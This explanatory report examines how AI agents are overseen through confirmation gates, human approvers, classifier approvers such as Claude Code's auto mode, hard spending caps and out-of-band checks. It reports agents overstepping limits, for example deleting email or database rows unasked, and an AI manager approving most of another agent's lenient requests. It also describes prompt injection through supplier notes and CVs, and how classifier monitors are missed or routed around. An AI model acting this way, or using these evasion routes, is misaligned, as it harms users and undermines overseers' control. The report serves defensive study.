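If an approver never answers, a gate that fails closed treats the silence as a refusal or keeps the action on hold. If silence counted as consent, a persuader could have the agent send its request overnight, when the approver is unlikely to see it. The same rule has to cover technical faults, or somebody could get a payment through by crashing the approval software.

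OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working after the user closes their computer, but it pauses when it needs confirmation. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, could ask for the user's feedback and sometimes continue without it, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Certain actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, required the user's input.

A gate that fails closed blocks the action when nobody answers, which can delay legitimate work. A supplier may charge a late fee because the only approver was on a plane, so an operator needs a deputy approver. Unanswered requests should also expire, because the facts may have changed by the time someone reads the request. The operator should leave a few actions outside the gate because failing to take them in time causes harm. For example, an agent that spots a fraudulent transfer may have only ten minutes to cancel it.

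### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI introduced a tiered scheme with Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* describes how OpenAI assessed both the goals a user might give the agent and the individual steps it might take, then assigned safeguards to the risky ones. As Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting tiers, the agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch it work, which OpenAI called "watch mode". It declined some high-risk tasks.

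ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator later in 2025, kept the scheme. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* gives an example of each tier: confirmation for a purchase, supervision for sending an email, and refusal of a bank transfer.

The refusals came from training, so a persuader could try to talk the model out of them. Supervision instead lets the user intervene. Yue could not intervene when her agent started deleting email while she was away from the computer. But supervision protects only users who pay attention, and it takes up much of the time an agent is meant to save.

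OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). Under the current rules, ChatGPT is still meant to ask in the chat before any action that could be hard to reverse or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as making a payment or confirming a booking.

By default, ChatGPT also asks before visiting a new website. The user can instead let it review each address and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

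The cloud browser's help page doesn't mention a supervised mode or list refused tasks, but it warns that ChatGPT may restrict an action and leave the last step to the user. Supervision lasted longer in Atlas, OpenAI's own browser. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* still said the agent pauses on sites such as banks to make sure the user is watching.

OpenAI doesn't say on the cloud browser page whether the model or separate software decides that an action needs confirmation. If the model decides, a persuader can try to convince it that a payment is only a test. Until it's clear which one decides, a user would be safer putting an enforced limit on the payment card and treating these confirmations as extra protection.

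### Safe Url: a check before data leaves

OpenAI has published more about how it handles leaks through web addresses, such as a link that sends a customer's phone number to an attacker's site. The agent may open such a link just by loading an image, so the user might not see it happen.

OpenAI's check for this is called *Safe Url*, and *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how it works. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, gathered the way a search engine does, with no access to anyone's conversations. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index and, if it is, lets the agent load it. An address that contains a user's private details is unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler would have had to find it on the public web.

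If the address isn't in the index, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the software either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer. The check covers page visits in Atlas, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

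The trigger is a lookup, so it works even when the persuader has convinced the agent. The warning also shows the data, not the agent's reason for sending it. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but a trusted site can redirect a visitor to a hostile one. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and people can learn from these to click through warnings without thinking.

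OpenAI limits its claim to data hidden in an address, and says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. Public addresses may also still leak a little information. An attacker could publish 10,000 pages, one for each possible four-digit code, and persuade the agent to open the page that matches the user's code. If the crawler had already indexed those pages, the lookup would allow the visit and the attacker would learn the code. That may be all the attacker needs, though stealing a whole document this way would be slow.

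## How often people stop a harmful action when asked

An approver may accept a harmful action even when the confirmation gate shows all the right details. Several studies have measured how often this happens. In some, an outsider manipulates the agent, as a persuader would, while in others the agent oversteps its instructions without any outside influence. Studies of overstepping are weaker evidence about persuaders because nobody in them tries to make the request look legitimate.

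People can scrutinize actions less carefully as they answer more approval prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites this as a problem with asking Claude Code users to approve each command.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that a classifier would take over most approvals. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

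Testers stopped dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to explain only part of the failure, since even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

The testers also added very little to the classifier. They caught only six commands that it allowed, and 110 commands got past both. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

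Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify the new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers who were, and probably read less carefully. They may therefore have stopped the command less often than real users would. But the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a persuader would try to make a harmful command look routine, so the study may also overstate how often people stop one in real use. The study can't show which effect is larger.

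The drop from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic reports no false denial rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were safe. The swapped command is better evidence because everyone should have refused it.

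Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for a whole piece of work. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they spot dangers in them, since many of those who reject a plan probably just want the work done another way.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5% had rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval entirely.

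Zhong and colleagues found the same habit in their 290 reports of coding agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, which can avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Few of the 290 reports involved manipulation, but the same settings also help a persuader.

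### When an outsider has manipulated the agent

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. An instruction injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

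The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to judge, six harmful and six legitimate. Each person used one of four displays, with 20 people and 240 decisions per display.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
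| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the approver reads a statement of the consequence, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. The display also quotes the user's instructions and links to the records behind the statement. The approver decides whether the action breaks the instructions.

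People who saw this display approved 24.2% of harmful requests, compared with 55.0% for people who saw only a short description. They also took about twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference in harmful approvals, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with 20 people per display.

It is less certain that assembling the facts into a statement works better than listing them in a log. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the statement, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The differences in comprehension and in approval of legitimate requests could also be zero. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero. When the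 harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each display.

In ordinary work, people probably miss more harmful requests than any of these approval rates suggest. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. An approver who sees one harmful request in several hundred is likely to miss a larger share of them. The participants were also unpaid volunteers from social media who judged made-up cases in sessions of about 20 minutes.

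To produce such statements outside a study, software has to work out the consequence itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call, tracks which data went into each file, and compares the result with the user's instructions, all without calling a language model. They tested it without human approvers on agents running two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each agent had 120 runs that contained an attack.

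When the software approved everything, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of those runs. When it blocked every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. Blocking also led each agent to complete four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

The Llama agent proposed a forbidden action in 58 runs and carried one out in six of them, so about one in ten got through the monitor. People using the best display approved about one in four harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the tests used different cases, but it suggests that software should block the harmful actions it can identify, without asking anyone. The monitor needs clear instructions from the user and a complete record of what the agent did. Attacks adapted to evade it cut its detection of multi-step violations from 86.2% to 75.0%.

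*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent has been manipulated. The study gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In the hiring task, a hidden instruction in a document changed the agent's ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

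With only a notice at the start, people reported something unusual 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe.

These people weren't deciding whether to approve an action, so the rates only measure how often they noticed a problem, and someone who notices a problem may still go ahead. The paper also gives conflicting group sizes, with roughly 100 people per type of warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. This makes the differences between the warnings less reliable than the low rates overall.

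Human supervision can still help against manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator agent, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Hossain and colleagues summarise the result as mixed, since supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

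### When the agent oversteps by itself

People could decide in advance what an agent may do, without the pressure of a pending request. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Nobody had manipulated the agent.

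One group approved or denied every action. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model picked for review, which included all seven that overstepped. The last group first set rules for whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act when spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things or accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | A model picks what to ask | Write rules in advance |
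|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overstepping actions approved, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overstepping than those who approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

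The rules did badly because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 245 overstepping actions in this group, 199 triggered a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

People seem to have found it hard to commit to a refusal. Both actions that read private information were outside the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. In a questionnaire before the task, participants had also said which actions an agent should never take. When an "ask" rule later required their approval for such actions, they approved 24 of 56.

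It isn't clear why people in this group approved so much more when asked. Stricter participants may have chosen "never", so that more of the prompts went to permissive ones. But that can't explain the low overall blocking rate, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this.

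Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people originally assigned, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group asked to approve each action was similar, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. Yan also counted every unrequested action as overstepping, however minor. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems reasonable. The blocking rates therefore don't measure how much harm people prevented.

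Anthropic examined real coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier was optional at the time, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to all use.

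### Attention as a budget

If each prompt makes people a little less careful, asking about a harmless action has a cost even when the person answers correctly. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and simulates how a gate might spend it. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C prompts. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per prompt until it reaches 20%. After n prompts:

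Reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, half after 50 prompts, and a fifth after 65. Turan applied these rates to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, about two-thirds of which needed approval or blocking. When the reviewer was prompted about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the prompts covered only the 64% of actions that a model had rated riskiest. Prompting less often let some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer was more alert for the rest.

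A persuader could exploit this by having the agent make many harmless requests before the harmful one. In the simulation, a gate that required confirmation for 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A gate that required confirmation for 26% of routine actions began to fail only after about 100.

This simulation involved no people, and its results follow from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed. Anthropic's testers got worse at stopping dangerous commands over a session, which supports the curve's general shape. But they stopped about 17% of those commands at the start, not 100%.

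Those measured rates allow a rough estimate of when fewer prompts would be safer:

P(stopped) = P(the person sees it) × P(the person refuses it, once seen)

If a confirmation gate prompts a person for every action, they have about a 5% chance of stopping a harmful action that comes after the 50th prompt. If it prompts them only a few times a day, they refuse about 17% of the harmful actions they see. Prompting less often is therefore safer if the prompts cover more than about 29% of harmful actions, since 0.29 × 17% is about 5%. Even if the prompts covered every harmful action, people would stop only about 17% of them, so fewer prompts aren't enough unless people also get better at judging them.

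The assembled display in the study by Hossain and colleagues seems to help with that, but it takes time. At 100 prompts a day, a median decision time of 16.3 seconds adds up to about 27 minutes, and 33.2 seconds adds up to about 55. (A few very slow decisions would raise both totals.)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, so an approver sees one every ten working days. Using the fuller display for every request would take an extra 4 hours and 42 minutes over those ten days. At the rates in the study, the fuller display would raise the chance of stopping the harmful request from 45% to 76%, but the approver would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Real approvers would probably refuse less often than people told to judge a set of requests, so both effects may be smaller in practice. Still, few companies would accept that many extra refusals for a 31-point increase in the chance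 of stopping one harmful request, unless the harm was severe.

The fuller display is much more affordable when the approver sees fewer requests:

| Prompts a day | Short description, 16.3 s each | Consequence display, 33.2 s each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 16 | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

Making 16 careful decisions takes a third as long as making 100 quick ones. The earlier estimate was four prompts a day for a busy agent whose confirmation gate holds only irreversible actions.

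### Where a person's approval helps

Reducing prompts is safe only if something else controls the actions that nobody reviews. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can affect, cut prompts by 84%. But if the sandbox is misconfigured, harmful commands can run without anyone seeing them. The paper concludes that every commercial method of reducing prompts either lets the agent do more without review or depends on a correctly configured sandbox.

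The timing of the remaining prompts matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made accidental mistakes. When checks were scheduled to minimise the expected total time, people finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the scheduled checks. This kind of schedule suits errors that can happen at any step, but a persuader could aim for a harmful payment between two checks. To guard against manipulation, the gate also has to hold the payment itself until the user confirms it.

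Approving a whole plan takes one decision, while approving each step might take dozens, and the 39% rejection rate suggests people take plans more seriously. There seems to be no published test of whether people can spot a plan that a persuader has influenced. A persuader may also reach the agent after the user approves the plan, for instance through an email the agent reads in the third step. Plan approval therefore works best when software holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does.

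People are also better at catching problems they can see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed its checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Nobody was manipulating this agent, but a persuader would want the harm to stay just as hidden, so the system has to make it visible.

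Drawing an approver's attention to a harmful action helps most when the approver can check the action easily. In tests by Li and colleagues, an interrupting alert raised how often people noticed a manipulated web-search answer from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings, where people had to compare several options to check the answer, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This supports showing a payee's old and new accounts together, as in the printer example.

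Hossain and colleagues suggest using people for the cases that software can't settle. In their system test, the monitor sometimes lacked the records to tell whether an action was safe. When they deliberately removed some of its records, blocking every uncertain action cut completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. A person could review those actions instead, with the missing evidence stated on the screen, while the software handles the clear violations.

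## Using a second AI model as the approver

An operator might make a second AI model the approver because its performance doesn't decline over repeated approval prompts. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but Anthropic found that its classifier kept stopping them at the same rate. However, the second model also responds to text, so a persuader may be able to fool it too.

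### The manager that usually said yes

Anthropic used a second AI model as an approver in the second phase of Project Vend. It gave Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, an AI manager nicknamed Seymour Cash, partly to stop the discounts and free goods. The manager told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and not to sell anything at a margin below 50%.

Anthropic reports that after the manager was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. The manager refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with a customer but granted about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund costs a shop as much as five 20% discounts on the same item, so the manager may have saved little. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the manager.

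These figures are only rough evidence about the manager, because some of the requests may have deserved approval and Anthropic kept changing Claudius's tools and instructions during the same period. Still, an approver that accepts eight requests in nine offers little protection once someone has persuaded the agent.

One cause was that the manager and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. This may have been an honest mistake by both agents, but a persuader's false story could get past both of them in the same way:

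P(both fooled) = P(agent fooled) × P(approver fooled, given that the agent is)

Suppose a false story has a 5% chance of fooling the agent and the same chance of fooling the approver. If the two models fail independently, the story fools both about once in 400 attempts. If they are always fooled by the same stories, it fools both about once in 20 attempts, and the approver adds no protection.

An approver model from a different company than the agent's should share fewer of the agent's failures, but perhaps only slightly fewer. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a paper on using models to advise legislators, warns that if all commercial models learn from similar data, a model acting as monitor may miss the most widespread failures. This argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how much the failures overlap.

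The other cause was that the manager received each customer's case from Claudius, which had often already accepted it. Models tend to agree with a stated view, a bias that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists among several from earlier research on models as judges. The manager at the Wall Street Journal accepted the forged board papers only after talking with Claudius. At Anthropic, the two agents sometimes chatted all night and congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence".

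*Beyond Accuracy* treats a model approver's ability to tell good work from bad and its readiness to approve as separate properties. The paper studies how seeing a record of another model's steps changes that readiness when the quality of the work stays the same. A persuader can succeed by making the approver more willing to say yes, even if it can still tell good requests from bad ones as well as before.

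### An approver that doesn't hear the agent

Anthropic took the opposite approach in auto mode, the setting in which a classifier takes over most approvals in Claude Code. As Anthropic described it in 2026, an action goes through these steps:

1. Some actions run without review. They include reading files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command.
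2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is itself a Claude model. The software first strips out the agent's messages, its descriptions of its actions, and everything its tools returned. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the actions themselves.
3. In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
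4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Anthropic strips out the agent's words so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user already approved it. It also strips out tool results, which keeps planted text away from the classifier. If a hidden note persuades the agent to send login keys to an outside website, the classifier doesn't see the note, only that the agent is about to send keys to a site the user didn't mention.

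In Anthropic's other tests, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier lacks the context to tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

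When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything the second agent does would look authorised. Auto mode therefore also runs the classifier on the handover, when it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the task.

Like Progent and CaMeL, the design relies on the user being honest. If a shop's support agent used it, the classifier would read a lying customer's story directly. The shop would do better to show its approver the order and payment records.

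### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What the table counts | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

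The second stage almost eliminates false denials, but it roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted this because a classifier that blocked one harmless action in 12 would constantly interrupt long tasks.

The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. The agent also overstepped in these cases without anyone persuading it. Anthropic's synthetic leaks are closer to what a persuader would want, but real leaks may look different.

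In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The fallback to a person limits how often an agent can retry, but it can't make up for a weak classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will often judge similar actions the same way. Even so, an operator whose agent handles money might want a person to step in after the first block.

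Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions is more favourable to the classifier. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm, defined as 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

The comparison has two weaknesses besides the possible difference in the kinds of work. The figures would also differ if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. A model did the grading, so it may have missed the same harms as the classifier.

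Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran adversarial tests on the classifier over two weeks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The main improvement was giving the classifier more facts about the system it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Those facts come from the system's own records, so the agent can't distort them.

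### An independent test with far more misses

Researchers outside Anthropic measured a much higher miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

The tasks imitated routine work in running software systems: cancelling jobs, clearing out stored files, deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could be vague about which items to change. The tasks also varied in how many items they involved and how risky a mistake would be. For each task, the researchers listed in advance what the agent could change and what it had to leave alone. In one, the agent was allowed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

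These cases are hard for auto mode because the harmful action looks almost identical to the legitimate one. To tell them apart, an approver has to know which job the user meant and who owns the other. Auto mode's classifier isn't shown the tool results that might contain this information. Ji and colleagues found that its decisions depended more on how broad an action was than on whether the user had authorised the target. It often flagged a command that deleted many branches at once, but rarely flagged one that deleted a single wrong branch.

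Many actions also never reached the classifier. Edits inside the project folder run without review, on the reasoning that a programmer can inspect and undo them later. In the test, that folder also held files recording the state of the simulated systems. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files directly, which had the same effect. Such edits made up 36.8% of all actions, and the miss rate reached 92.9% on tasks that involved clearing out stored files.

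Unreviewed edits explain only part of the result. Among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. When the task involved live systems, auto mode blocked more legitimate and unauthorised actions alike. Its false denial rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, and it still missed 74.7% of the unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions in these cases instead of refusing them.

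The researchers don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since the two tests used very different actions. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 selected actions, so neither number measures how often auto mode fails in everyday use. The independent test used only one agent model, ran each task only once, and relied mainly on another Claude model to label the actions, although that model agreed well with human labels on a sample of 50. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about code repositories, which might help with the branch tasks. No repeat of the test seems to have been published.

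Nobody was manipulating the agent in this study either, but a persuader often wants this kind of action, an ordinary one aimed at the wrong target. A payment to a fraudster's account looks like any other supplier payment. A model given only the instruction "pay the printer" and a proposed transfer cannot check whether the account is the printer's, but ordinary code can compare the account number with those used in the last 14 payments.

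### Hard limits beneath the model

*FormalJudge* (2026) criticises using one probabilistic system to supervise another. It instead has a language model turn the requirements into a formal specification that software can check. Across three benchmarks, this did 16.6% better on average than using a model as the judge. The model can still translate a requirement wrongly, so the result depends on the quality of the specification.

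*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that a judge's accuracy matters less than its position in the system. It recommends treating the judge, and any model a developer adds to correct it, as an adviser. Otherwise each new model needs another to check it, and the same false story might fool them all.

For an agent that spends money, that means an action runs only if two conditions hold:

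Action runs = (hard limit allows it) AND (model approver allows it)

Suppose a model approver misses 17% of fraudulent payments. With no other protection, one fraudulent request for $10,000 costs $1,700 on average and $10,000 at worst. If the enforcement point also has a $500 daily cap, it rejects that request whatever the approver decides. A fraudulent request for $500 still costs $85 on average, but repeated requests can't take more than $500 in a day. The approver therefore reduces the average loss within a maximum set by the cap. This works only if the approver can't raise the cap, since an attacker could otherwise persuade it to.

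The maximum matters more when many agents share one approver, because a blind spot in that approver exposes all of them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan by November 2026.

Some rules that sound like hard limits still depend on a model. Auto mode's "hard denies" category covers actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier is designed never to approve these, even if the user asks, but it first has to recognise that an action belongs in the category. By contrast, Claude Code applies the user's own permission rules before the classifier runs, so a rule that blocks a particular command doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement. The manager's 50% margin rule in Project Vend was only a message to Claudius, with no such enforcement.

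However, many rules are too hard to express in code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files and estimated how many had a matching built-in control. An automated classifier found matches for 16.6% of the rules, but human reviewers agreed with only 35% of those matches, so the true share is probably nearer 6%. For example, Claude Code's permission rules can't enforce "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains.

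A model approver is useful for rules like these, where the alternative may be no check at all. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

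## Checking a request through a separate channel

Out-of-band verification means checking a request through a channel that neither the persuader nor the agent controls. If a supplier seems to have changed banks, for example, someone can phone the supplier and ask.

### A supplier with new bank details

In the earlier example of the printing firm, a payments agent believed a fraudster's email about a change of banks. Suppose it now tries to switch the printer's record to the fraudster's account. The check works as follows:

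1. The enforcement point holds every change to a supplier's bank details, whether or not the agent finds it suspicious.
2. The software looks up the phone number that the company stored when it first signed a contract with the printer. It ignores any number in the email.
3. An employee calls the stored number and asks for the printer's bookkeeper by name.
4. The employee asks whether the firm has changed banks and, if so, has the bookkeeper read out the new account number.
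5. If that number matches the held request, the software makes that one change. If the bookkeeper knows nothing about it, the software rejects the change. If nobody answers, the old account stays on file.

In step 4, the employee shouldn't read out the number and ask if it's right, because a busy bookkeeper may say yes without checking.

Someone who has completely convinced the agent still has to take over the printer's phone line or persuade the bookkeeper too. The same steps work for orders from inside the company. If the finance director appears to have emailed a demand for an urgent transfer, someone calls the director on the number in the staff directory.

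### When a channel is really separate

The check fails if the persuader supplies the contact details used for it. A patient persuader can do this in two stages, sending the printer's "new phone number" in March and its "new bank details" in April. The company therefore has to confirm any change to a stored contact through the old contact, and the agent must not be able to edit stored contacts.

The check also fails if the agent can read or answer messages in the separate channel, because the persuader can then use the agent to pass the check. This matters less with a human clerk, who can't access the finance director's phone, but a personal assistant agent may have access to almost every channel its owner uses.

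*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets rules for out-of-band checks when people log in to online services. Both channels may end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent that controls its owner's whole computer may break that condition, so a separate phone that the agent can't reach is safer.

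The guidelines forbid email as an out-of-band channel because an intruder may need only a password to open the account, and attackers can intercept messages or reroute them by tampering with the internet's address system. In supplier fraud, the intruder may already be in the supplier's mailbox, so a reply asking for confirmation could go straight to them. An accounts agent also often works in the company's inbox, in which case email is not a separate channel.

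NIST accepts phone calls and text messages as the separate channel, with restrictions. It advises first checking for signs that the stored number may now reach someone else, such as a recent SIM change or a move to another network. A code must work only once and expire within 10 minutes.

NIST no longer accepts a method in which the user compares a code on two screens and presses "approve". People approved without comparing, and attackers sent so many requests that some users approved one to make them stop. The user must now transfer the code from one channel to the other, much as the bookkeeper has to read out the account number.

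Even a good channel can't protect someone who gives the code away. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web version of these rules, states that out-of-band authentication is not phishing-resistant. Dehghantanha points out that account security traditionally assumes a human user who can recognise and resist such tricks, but an injection may get an agent to reveal its credentials. Codes should therefore go to a person, and the agent should have no access to them.

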